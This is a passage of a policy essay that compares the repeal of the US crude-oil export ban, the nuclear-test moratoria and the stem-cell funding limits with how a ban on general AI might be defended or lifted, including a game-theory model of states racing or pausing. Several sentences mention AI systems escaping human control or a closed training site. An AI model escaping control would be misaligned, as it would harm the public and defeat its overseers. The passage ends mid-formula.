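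In September 2015 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, also found that repeal would leave petrol prices unchanged or slightly lower. In one case with high American output, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Does Lifting the US Ban on Oil Exports Really Make a Difference?* (2015), American crude would be $14 a barrel cheaper than Brent with the ban and $8 cheaper without it. Petrol would cost about $2.20 a gallon either way. Refiners would lose the full $6 a barrel difference, partly because American crude would cost more and partly because the world price that sets their revenue would fall.

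Resources for the Future, a research institute, noted that the four studies reached much the same conclusion despite using very different models, as did later studies from Brookings and the Aspen Institute. Oil companies' donations to think tanks are a reason for some caution, but government analysts agreed with the conclusion, and the reasoning is sound. CRUDE was right that nobody could be certain, but the ban it was asking drivers to defend probably cost them a little money.

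### Unions, environmental groups and foreign governments

Labour groups, whose interest was close to their employers', joined the refiners because they feared that unionised refinery jobs would disappear, according to DeHart's *Congress Approves Export of U.S. Crude Oil*. Environmental groups wanted less drilling and had no wish to help refiners. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, called its briefing *Lift the Ban, Cook the Climate*. The GAO's experts gave the environmental groups some support, warning that extra production could increase greenhouse-gas emissions, oil spills and risks to groundwater, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Oil Exports Would Worsen Global Warming, Government Auditors Say*.

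This was a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition, in which refiners supplied most of the money and environmental groups supplied the moral argument. It held together only as long as neither group was offered anything but the ban. Refiners wanted cheap crude and environmentalists wanted lower emissions, so an opponent could give one group what it wanted without giving the other anything.

Both sides of the debate invoked foreign governments mostly to support their arguments. The House's repeal bill, *H.R. 702*, said that American exports could improve the security of European allies and Israel. An API television advertisement named "Iran and Russia" as the ones who loved the export ban, according to DeSmog's *American Petroleum Institute Touts Oil Exports to Fend Off Iran, Russia* (2015). The article pointed out that some API members did business with both countries. The Obama administration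 gave Mexico a practical concession by letting companies swap light American crude for heavy Mexican oil.

### The bargain of December 2015

The House passed the repeal bill in October 2015, and the White House threatened to veto it. In the Senate, repeal bills got through two committees but never reached a floor vote, because supporters lacked the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. DeHart reports that even some Republicans facing re-election worried that petrol prices might rise and voters would blame them.

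The spending bill that Congress had to pass in December to keep the government open offered a way to end the ban. At the start of the talks, McConnell told Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, that repeal was what he wanted most, according to Reuters (2015). Few of Reid's colleagues supported repeal, but two Democrats from energy-producing states, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Manchin, badly wanted it. Reid saw that he could get a lot in return for agreeing to it.

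In exchange for lifting the ban, Democrats got a five-year extension of tax credits for wind and solar power. The wind credit had already expired and the solar credit was due to expire in 2016. Many Democrats had asked for a ten-year or permanent extension, while the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch lobbied Republicans to refuse any extension. Reid told the Senate that the credits would prevent over ten times as much carbon pollution as oil exports would cause (Congressional Record, 2015). The extension gave Democrats who had opposed oil exports on climate grounds a reason to vote for lifting the ban.

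Congressional leaders also split the package into two House votes so that a different majority could pass each part. Republicans carried the tax measures first. A day later, on 18 December, the House passed the spending bill by 316 votes to 113, with Democrats making up for conservatives who opposed it. The Senate then combined the two and passed the package by 65 to 33, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Spending Bill to End Oil Export Ban* (2015) reports. President Obama signed it the same day.

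The refiners got much less. The law let independent refiners leave out 75 per cent of their oil transport costs when they calculated a tax deduction worth 6 per cent of their income from oil. At a 35 per cent tax rate, a refiner could save at most 1.575 per cent of its transport costs (0.75 × 0.06 × 0.35), or 19 cents on a barrel that cost $12 to move by rail. The hypothetical East Coast refinery would save about $21 million a year if it kept using the trains, compared with the $438 million it stood to lose. A refiner with no taxable income would save nothing. Congress's tax staff estimated that the measure would cost $1.9 billion over ten years. Refiners told DeHart's firm or others in the trade that it would hardly help.

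Shipowners did somewhat better. Owners of American-flagged ships had wanted a rule requiring exported crude to travel on their vessels. Instead, the annual subsidy for each ship in a military reserve programme rose from $3.1 million to around $5 million. Only two of the programme's 57 ships were tankers. The companies that carried crude between American ports, which had the most to fear from repeal, used ships outside the programme.

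The side payments therefore depended on who had votes in Congress, not on who stood to lose from repeal. Democratic leaders could block repeal, so they received a large concession, and much of the money went to wind and solar companies that had no part in the fight over crude. Once the Democrats had agreed, the refiners could no longer block repeal and had little left to bargain with. Some environmentalists thought the Democrats had settled for too little. An expert at Friends of the Earth called it "incredible" that they would give up the ban for five years of tax credits.

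### What happened to the oil

By the time the ban ended, exporting crude was hardly worthwhile anymore. The price gap between American crude and Brent was below $1 a barrel in January 2016. In the first two months, companies shipped only about 27,000 barrels a day to countries the ban had closed to them. Exports later rose to almost 3 million barrels a day in 2019.

Refiners' worries about repeal were justified. The GAO found that in four of the five largest oil-producing states, the price of crude rose by 4 to 9 per cent relative to world prices in the months after repeal. The gap between petrol and crude prices, a rough measure of refiners' profit, fell by 9 to 17 per cent in 2016. Tanker and barge shipments from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast fell by 57 per cent that year.

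The repeal law lets the president restrict crude exports for up to a year after declaring a national emergency, and then renew the restriction (U.S. Code, *Oil exports, safety valve, and maritime security*, 2018). In 2026 a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz raised the possibility of new limits. By August oil executives and White House officials were working together to prevent them, according to *‘All hands on deck’* (Lefebvre and Bikales, 2026). In September Trump said he was "very seriously" considering a ban on diesel exports (CBS News, *Trump is eyeing an export ban on U.S. diesel*).

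Refiners profited from the old ban because it restricted exports of crude, which they buy, but not of the fuels they make from it. A ban on diesel exports would restrict what they sell, so it would hurt them as the old ban hurt crude producers. Nogueras Ramos (2026), in *Trump's proposed diesel exports ban could hurt Texas refineries*, reports experts' warnings that a diesel ban would devastate the energy sector.

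### A price for what the ban forbids

Oil producers had little reason to fight the ban until shale made it expensive for them. After that, they could calculate their loss on any day by subtracting one published price from another. That figure gave chief executives a reason to spend money fighting the ban, and senators from oil states could show it to their colleagues.

But the size of the gap alone does not explain the timing of repeal. The gap was widest in 2011, serious lobbying began in 2013, and repeal came when the gap had nearly closed. By then the producers had built their coalition, and a collapse in oil prices had made petrol cheap, so politicians were less afraid of being blamed for the next increase. Oil had also become cheap in the mid-1980s, but American producers had no glut to export then, and the ban survived.

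AI developers' ability to put a figure on their losses would depend on how many countries joined a ban. If the United States alone banned general AI, American developers could use foreign developers' quarterly sales to estimate what they were missing. Under a worldwide ban, they would have no lawful market for comparison and could offer only a forecast. This is a good reason to expect a weaker repeal campaign under a worldwide ban, at least until a development like the shale boom made the forgone gain obvious.

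Makers of narrow tools might also profit the way refiners did. A cap on training would reduce demand for chips and data centres, and computing might become cheaper. If its price fell by 10 per cent, a narrow-tool company that spent $3 billion a year on computing would save $300 million. The saving would give the company a second reason to defend the ban, which would already protect it from competition from general systems. It would come at the expense of chipmakers and cloud companies, as the refiners' gains came at the expense of oil producers.

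### Paying the defenders to give way

A campaign to lift an AI ban might be able to afford better compensation than the refiners got. In the earlier example, five developers would gain $50 billion from repeal and ten narrow-tool companies would lose $20 billion, so the developers could compensate those companies in full and keep $30 billion. (Governments have also paid opponents to accept restrictions, as when the United States paid its weapons laboratories to accept limits on nuclear tests.) But the oil case suggests that the developers might not need to compensate the companies in full. They could offer the ban's supporters in Congress something they valued more, such as money for workers who lose their jobs, and attach repeal to a bill that had to pass.

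A bargain of that kind would be much harder to strike over general AI, because nobody thought that exporting crude oil could cause a catastrophe. Environmental groups believed that exports would worsen climate change, which is serious, but the extra harm from each barrel was small, and Reid could weigh it against the emissions that wind and solar power would prevent. A senator who believes that general AI might escape human control would have no comparable benefit to weigh against that risk. One who thinks the danger is remote could still be tempted, so groups seeking to lift the ban would have good reason to spend money persuading legislators that the risk is small before offering them anything in return.

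The oil law's emergency clause also reassured doubters, because it let a president halt exports if they caused a shortage. Legislators could write a similar clause into a repeal of an AI ban, but it would help much less if someone had already copied a dangerous model and taken it abroad.

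## National governments: the moratoria on nuclear tests since 1958

A government that banned general AI could later become the most powerful advocate for lifting the ban. Unlike an oil company, which has to persuade legislators, a government can change its own law or withdraw from a treaty, and it may want to as soon as it suspects that a rival is getting ahead. Governments have faced the same temptation with nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the pause lasted less than three years. The United States stopped again in 1992 and has not set off a nuclear explosion since.

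### The pause of 1958

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). One American test in 1954 was nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member. Fear of fallout spread around the world. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly because he thought the tests made the United States look like a warmonger. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, and the Pentagon argued that the country needed tests to keep its lead over the Soviet Union.

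The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would unilaterally stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. A day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through some last tests in September and October. The Soviet Union was still testing in the first days of the talks, and Eisenhower (1958) complained about this in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

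Britain joined the moratorium only after the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information. Britain did not want to discuss a halt until it had finished developing its own weapons, so the United States changed its law in 1958 to allow such sharing with its allies, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*.

### Officials who feared secret tests

The American campaign to end the pause came mostly from inside the government. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, wanted to develop small battlefield weapons. He argued that the Soviets could muffle an underground explosion so that nobody could tell it from an earthquake. A scientist at Los Alamos, the rival laboratory, disagreed with him. John McCone, the new chairman of the AEC, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests until the others could be detected. The defence secretary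 passed on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's worries about extending the pause in 1959, according to a list of documents in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Time reported that Eisenhower overruled the Pentagon and the AEC that year and extended the pause by two months. A few weeks later Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York called for new underground tests. Time's *The Atom* treated his call as the start of a political fight over a subject that the public had barely discussed.

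New measurements from American underground tests in late 1958 helped the critics by suggesting that the Geneva system would be reliable only for explosions of 20 kilotons or more, four times the scientists' figure. When the Americans presented this in Geneva, the Soviets treated it as a diversion. The Soviets were right to doubt it, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

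The two sides never agreed on inspections. The United States first wanted 20 a year, and President John F. Kennedy was later willing to consider five or six. The Soviets offered two or three, and at times none. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. A state that had fallen behind in AI might refuse inspection for the same reason, even if it was obeying the ban.

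After 1959 the United States was no longer formally committed to the moratorium, but it still did not test. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his own military, and on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, he resumed testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric ones the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed with Britain in 1963 banned all but underground tests, which was close to what McCone had wanted. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have defeated it in the Senate, but they accepted it on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty dealt with the fallout that had frightened voters and let the laboratories continue their work. Developers could seek a similar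 compromise on general AI that let them train powerful models at closed sites but not sell them to the public. Voters would notice little change, although a system that escaped from a closed site could do as much harm as any other.

### The pause since 1992

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Congress then imposed a nine-month halt. The law allowed a few tests in the three years after the halt and none after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton kept extending the halt and carried out none of the allowed tests.

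Clinton also gave the weapons laboratories other work to replace testing. Under the stockpile stewardship programme, they check and maintain old warheads with supercomputers, giant lasers and X-ray machines, and with "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. By the end of the 1990s the programme cost roughly $4.5 billion a year. When Clinton announced in 1995 that he would seek a complete ban, he cited assurances from the laboratories' directors that they could maintain the weapons this way. Their support mattered a good deal to him because senators would have listened to them if they had asked for more tests.

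Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Republican senators argued that it would hold back the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries would cheat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The American pause in testing continued despite the vote and despite India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998, although under the 1992 law those tests removed the legal bar to American ones. Since then the pause has continued because each president has chosen to keep it.

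In October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that some people thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary soon denied any plan for explosive tests, and the United States had carried out none by late September 2026.

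Trump's reason was a fear of secret tests, which Teller would have recognised. The United States accuses China of carrying out a very small test in June 2020 inside a large underground chamber, which muffles the shock. The available data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty. Monitors cannot inspect the site at short notice because the treaty is not in force. In separate remarks in September, the director said he believed the White House was still exploring a return to testing.

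So far, though, the administration has responded by trying to improve detection. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

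### Why the second pause held

| | 1958–61 | Since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Doubtful for underground tests below 5 or even 20 kilotons | Very likely above one kiloton; doubtful for the smallest tests |
| Value of another test | High for laboratories that wanted smaller weapons | Low for the United States, higher for countries that have tested less |
| Compensation for the laboratories | None until the 1963 treaty let them test underground | Stockpile stewardship |
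| Rivals | A Soviet military that also wanted tests, and a crisis over Berlin | No major power testing openly since 1996 |

Nobody can be certain which of the four differences mattered most, because there are only two cases to compare. Better detection is probably not the only reason the second pause has lasted, since that pause has survived an accusation of the kind of cheating that critics feared in 1958.

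The falling value of each additional test looks more important. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, so it knows more than any other country about how the weapons behave. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The physicist Hans Bethe made a similar case in 1958, telling the government that a halt would preserve an American lead. But according to State Department records, an official working group could not agree that year on whether a halt would help or hurt the country militarily. The laboratories also had unfinished designs they wanted to try.

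Stewardship worked because the laboratories had one customer, the government, which could pay them as much for not testing as for testing. Stewardship has since attracted private firms. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes a fusion plant that a start-up is building in Albuquerque to expose weapons parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. The start-up could lose business if real tests resumed, so it has a reason to favor the moratorium.

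General AI today is more like nuclear weapons in 1958 than in 1992, because developers expect their next model to be far more useful than their last. A ban would also come before anyone had general AI, whereas the nuclear powers kept their bombs when they stopped testing. Compensating developers would cost much more than compensating the weapons scientists did. What a year of stewardship cost in the 1990s equals about a third of one per cent of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion stock-market value. A government could more easily afford to compensate its own military AI programmes and their contractors, perhaps by funding them to work on detecting illegal training runs. But the money that kept weapons scientists content also kept the United States able to resume testing, and AI teams could likewise restart quickly if the government kept paying them and running their computers.

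### When a state would rather pause

Critics of an AI ban often say that no state would comply with one, because whichever state cheated would win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that is true. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that develops superintelligence safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *C*. A winner that paused is always safe, but one that raced is safe only with probability *s*. The authors set *s* at 0.85, a 15 per cent risk of disaster, based on surveys of AI researchers.

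Racing makes a state faster than a rival that pauses. The size of this boost is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If *P* is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when:

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

It prefers to pause even while its rival races when:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

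Take two equal rivals (*P* = 0.5) in a contest where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), with σ at 0.2. The boost is then 0.75, and the two thresholds come out at 0.76 and 2.16. If both governments think that losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, *C* is 1, which lies between the thresholds. Each state's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
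| It pauses | 0.500 | 0.219 |
| It races | 0.475 | 0.275 |

Each state does best by copying the other. Both prefer pausing together to racing together, but neither will pause unless it trusts the other to pause too, so inspections matter a great deal. Below 0.76, both would race whatever the other did, and above 2.16, both would pause.

This changes when one rival is ahead. If one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning and *C* is still 1, the leader pauses and the follower races, each despite the other's choice. The leading and trailing American developers split in much the same way over a slowdown.

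But the model's pause is much milder than a ban on general AI. Two states that pause in the model still develop superintelligence, only more slowly and safely, and one of them still wins the whole prize, which nobody would win under a lasting ban. If each state gets nothing while both keep the ban, and a state that breaks it alone is sure to win the race, then breaking it is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and a state would keep the ban only if *C* were at least 5.67. A state would always break the ban if its rival did, because it would face the same 15 per cent risk of disaster either way. Governments would have to fear disaster far more to keep a permanent ban than to accept the paper's pause.

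In practice, much depends on how bad officials believe a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues think officials' estimates are rising, and cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists and the government safety institutes that opened from 2023. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They admit that a state is not a single player, since a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest. Eisenhower and Khrushchev each had generals who wanted to test, and under a ban on AI, officials, and probably companies, on both sides would tell their leaders that the rival was cheating.

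### Where the industry would go

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a ban in the United States alone would not stop general AI. Computing power, capital and talent would move to another country, possibly one that is not a democracy, and the people in charge would have learned to avoid control by voters. Leicht was responding to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre bill.

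Investors can send money abroad in a day, and researchers can follow within months if another country gives them visas. A data centre cannot move, and its chips could be used elsewhere only with a new building and a great deal of electricity. Leicht doubts that the bill's limits on hardware exports would prevent a move, because they do not cover chips already abroad and supply chains would shift over time. China's developers would not need to move.

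Supporters of a ban answer that a treaty could cover every important country. If its members put all large clusters of chips under inspection, as Barnett proposes, a company that left the United States would have no lawful place to train a large model. Leicht accepts that this would solve the problem but doubts that governments can achieve it. He argues that the United States has too little influence over its allies and China, and that a single country that refused to join could attract the whole industry. He also expects American politicians to pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later.

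France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years, China until 1980, but the three original parties kept to it. French tests took nothing away from the American laboratories, whose scientists were not going to move to France. One refusal would do more damage to an AI ban, because a country that welcomed AI developers could take over the industry its rivals had given up. That country would need advanced chips, which very few companies make, so a treaty that included the countries where those companies operate might survive without many others.

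The drafters of such a treaty would also have to avoid giving its opponents a veto. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) explains that the conference negotiating the test-ban treaty worked by consensus and could not agree, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. But the treaty takes effect only when all 44 listed countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

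### Governments' positions in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, was close to accepting a ban. Trump still treated superintelligence as a race to win and wanted no slowdown. In July 2025, China had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which would give China a larger say in international rules without obliging it to stop building stronger models.

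On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web, but agreed on no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

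Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He has no power to impose one. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council, and a treaty would bind them only if they joined it. Most leading AI developers are in those two countries, so a ban adopted without them would leave nearly all work on general AI unaffected.

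## Patients: the limits on US funding of stem-cell research, 2001–2009

From 2001 to 2009 the US government refused to pay for research on most embryonic stem cells, and people with incurable diseases led the campaign against this policy. They had no product to sell and couldn't know whether the research would ever help them. People whose lives general AI might one day save would be in much the same position. The stem-cell campaigners still organised well, mainly because disease charities already existed.

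### What the limits left legal

Embryonic stem cells come from a human embryo about a week old and can develop into almost any tissue in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to replace the brain cells that die in Parkinson's disease, or the insulin-producing cells that many people with diabetes lack. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo, which many opponents of abortion regard as killing. The extracted cells can divide indefinitely in a laboratory, and scientists call each such population a line.

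On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. There were more than 60 of them, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001). To qualify, a line had to come from a spare embryo created by a fertility clinic and donated with informed consent and without payment. The government would not fund work on lines from embryos destroyed after that date, or the creation or cloning of embryos for research.

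Companies, charities and states could still pay for all of this work. The policy even slightly improved researchers' position, because the federal government had funded no such research before Bush took office, as the White House stressed five years later. A ban on general AI would be far stricter because it would prohibit the work no matter who paid for it.

Bush's compromise got a mixed reception. The National Right to Life Committee disliked federal funding even for the old lines but praised him for protecting the embryos he could still save, according to *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*. The main patients' coalition, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research (CAMR), said 60 freely available lines would be "a great start". Perry (2001), writing for the Alliance for Aging Research in *President Bush Fails Leadership Test on Stem Cell Research*, was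 much harsher. Only about 21 lines ever became available. In June 2004, 142 patient organisations, universities and scientific societies asked Bush to reconsider (Times Higher Education, *President Bush urged to expand policy on stem cell research*, 2004).

### How charities solved the free-rider problem

The White House estimated that stem-cell research might lead to treatments for diseases affecting 128 million Americans. These patients were what Olson called a latent group, and many were also too ill to campaign.

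Disease charities had already brought some of these people together for other reasons. Parents gave money to a diabetes charity because their child was ill, and people with Parkinson's joined a group for advice and company. The charities could then use their staff and mailing lists for politics, so the lobbying was a by-product of the kind Olson describes.

CAMR brought these charities together with research institutions. Coghill lists eight founding members in 2001, including the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, the Parkinson's Action Network, the Christopher Reeve Paralysis Foundation and Harvard University. CAMR at first aimed to keep the existing funding policy, and began seeking to change policy only when Bush announced his limits.

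The coalition's members did much of its work themselves. The press contacts on its *Statement on President's Council on Bioethics* (2002) worked for the Reeve and diabetes charities. *Coalition helps keep our embryonic stem cell work legal*, a post by California's stem-cell agency (CIRM), reports that a National Multiple Sclerosis Society staff member followed state politics for CAMR, which tracked bills and ballot measures in 19 states in a single year. The board met every week. One of the coalition's presidents came from the Prevent Cancer Foundation (2012) and another from the Parkinson's Action Network.

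In this way, 128 million people came to be represented by about 100 organisations, few enough to notice which of them weren't helping. The universities among them also had a concentrated interest of their own, because they would receive the research grants. Without them, patients might have found it much harder to keep up a 12-year campaign.

Patients were still the coalition's most persuasive speakers. Christopher Reeve, the actor who had played Superman, lobbied for stem-cell research from his wheelchair until he died in October 2004. In 2006, Michael J. Fox, an actor with Parkinson's disease, appeared in advertisements for candidates who supported the research. Cordy, who also had Parkinson's, told a Senate subcommittee that he was giving it a view from "the waiting room of biomedical science".

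### California pays instead

The limits covered only federal money, so states could fund the research themselves. California's legislature blocked a billion-dollar plan to do so. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes and whose mother had Alzheimer's disease, then led a campaign to put a larger plan to the voters.

Klein's measure, Proposition 71, authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research and added a right to conduct the research to California's constitution. Voters approved it on 2 November 2004 by 59 per cent to 41, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2004)*. California Healthline's *Approval of Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research Examined* reports that the bonds would raise an average of $295 million a year for a decade. That was about 12 times annual federal spending on human embryonic stem-cell research.

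The campaign raised more than $25 million, and its opponents raised about $400,000. Beliefnet (2004) reports that the supporters' money came from Silicon Valley investors, billionaires such as Bill Gates, and wealthy parents of sick children. Klein gave about $3 million. One evangelical millionaire gave nearly half of the opponents' money. The opposing committee, backed by Catholic and anti-abortion groups, also claimed to speak for the sick, calling itself Doctors, Patients and Taxpayers for Fiscal Responsibility.

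These donors fit Oliver and Marwell's idea of a critical mass. A common disease affects some rich families, and a few of them can pay for a campaign that helps everyone with the disease. Taxpayers had little reason to resist, because repaying the bonds with interest would take about $200 million a year for 30 years, less than $6 a year for each Californian.

Klein backed another campaign in 2020, and voters narrowly approved a further $5.5 billion for stem-cell research. He gave $8.08 million of the $19.73 million the campaign received, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*.

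### Two vetoes and an order

The campaign won over Congress but not the president. The Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act would have allowed federal funding for research on stem-cell lines from embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise discard. In Stem Cell Battles' *Sarah Palin and Christopher Reeve*, a parent who campaigned for the bill counted 518 organisations for it and 17 against, all 17 of them religious or ideological. An endorsement commits an organisation to very little, so the count is better evidence of broad support than of strong support.

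The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 37 in July 2006, and Bush stopped it with the first veto of his presidency. The House voted 235 to 193 to override the veto, 51 votes short of the two-thirds needed. Bush vetoed a similar bill in June 2007.

President Barack Obama lifted the limits by executive order on 9 March 2009, less than two months after he took office. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry and research group, credits CAMR's leaders and members with the new funding guidelines, though praise from an ally is weak evidence. The change of president was clearly decisive, but Obama's Republican opponent, John McCain, had voted for both of the vetoed bills, so the campaign had evidently won support in both parties before the election.

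Some restrictions remained. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment, a clause that Congress has attached to spending bills since the 1990s, still barred federal money for making new lines, because making them destroys embryos. Scientists could use federal grants to study a new line only if someone else had paid to create it. Under the 2009 guidelines, the line also had to come from a spare fertility-clinic embryo, which excluded embryos created or cloned for research. Fierce Healthcare's *New Stem Cell Action Coalition Launches Campaign Supporting Embryonic Stem Cell Research* shows that patients' groups were still preparing to fight the amendment in late 2010. A federal judge had briefly halted the funding that summer on the ground that it violated the amendment.

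### A substitute that needed no embryos

By then scientists had another source of similar cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto used four genes to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his team and one in Wisconsin announced that they had done the same with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells can also develop into almost any tissue, but making them does not destroy an embryo, so the government could fund the work freely.

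When Bush vetoed the second bill, he had also ordered the health department to support research on alternative sources of such cells, and he celebrated the discovery in his next State of the Union address. Supporters of the limits could now argue that patients would lose little if the limits stayed. Many scientists replied that they still needed embryonic cells for comparison, and that the early methods of making the new cells carried a risk of cancer.

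The limits ended 16 months after the discovery, so it didn't preserve them. It probably did more to reduce patients' interest in the restrictions that remained. CAMR closed in 2013 with the Dickey–Wicker Amendment still in force. Its president told members that federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research was no longer a primary issue, according to a *Science* report excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. CAMR had also won most of what it wanted, and the lawsuit behind the judge's order had just failed, so the substitute was not the only reason for the loss of interest.

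Narrow AI tools could similarly weaken patients' opposition to a ban on general AI. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of living to see a cure if general AI is legal and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Lifting the ban would raise her chance by 20 percentage points. If narrow tools raised her chance under the ban to 25 per cent, lifting it would add only five points, and she would have much less reason to join a campaign. Defenders of a ban would therefore do well to fund narrow tools early, as Bush funded alternatives to embryonic stem cells.

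Tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would probably stay legal. But general models already do medical work too. Anthropic's founders have told investors that the company's work can cut the time to write a clinical-trial report from months to minutes. If a ban removed such models, a narrow tool would first have to make up for that loss.

### Companies and think tanks that speak of patients

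The medical case against restricting AI now comes mostly from people who are not speaking as patients. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". It listed medical breakthroughs first among the things more capable AI could bring, ahead of scientific research, productivity and lower costs. It also argued that China would not stop and that many of the worst risks were speculative. The statement quoted no patient, doctor or medical charity.

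ITIF did not explain why medical progress would need the systems the bill prohibits. Sanders and Casar's definition covers human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, which would leave out a program that only designs drugs. ITIF could have made a stronger point about the bill's list of precursor traits, since a drug-design program might also be able to design a chemical weapon.

The boldest promise came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in a video for investors in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called this impossible and that other doctors objected too. Amodei was selling shares at the time. He also said that society would trust only a company that got the risks right, but a campaign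 against a ban could easily use the promise and leave out that condition.

Stinson (2026) argues in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, that holding back AI in medicine puts patients at risk. That is an argument against rules on medical tools, and someone who supports a ban confined to general AI could accept all of it.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risk of human extinction, makes the medical argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

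His calculation counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once, launching it now rather than never raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The limit is that high largely because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent, according to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on an online forum.

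He then allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after success (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to:

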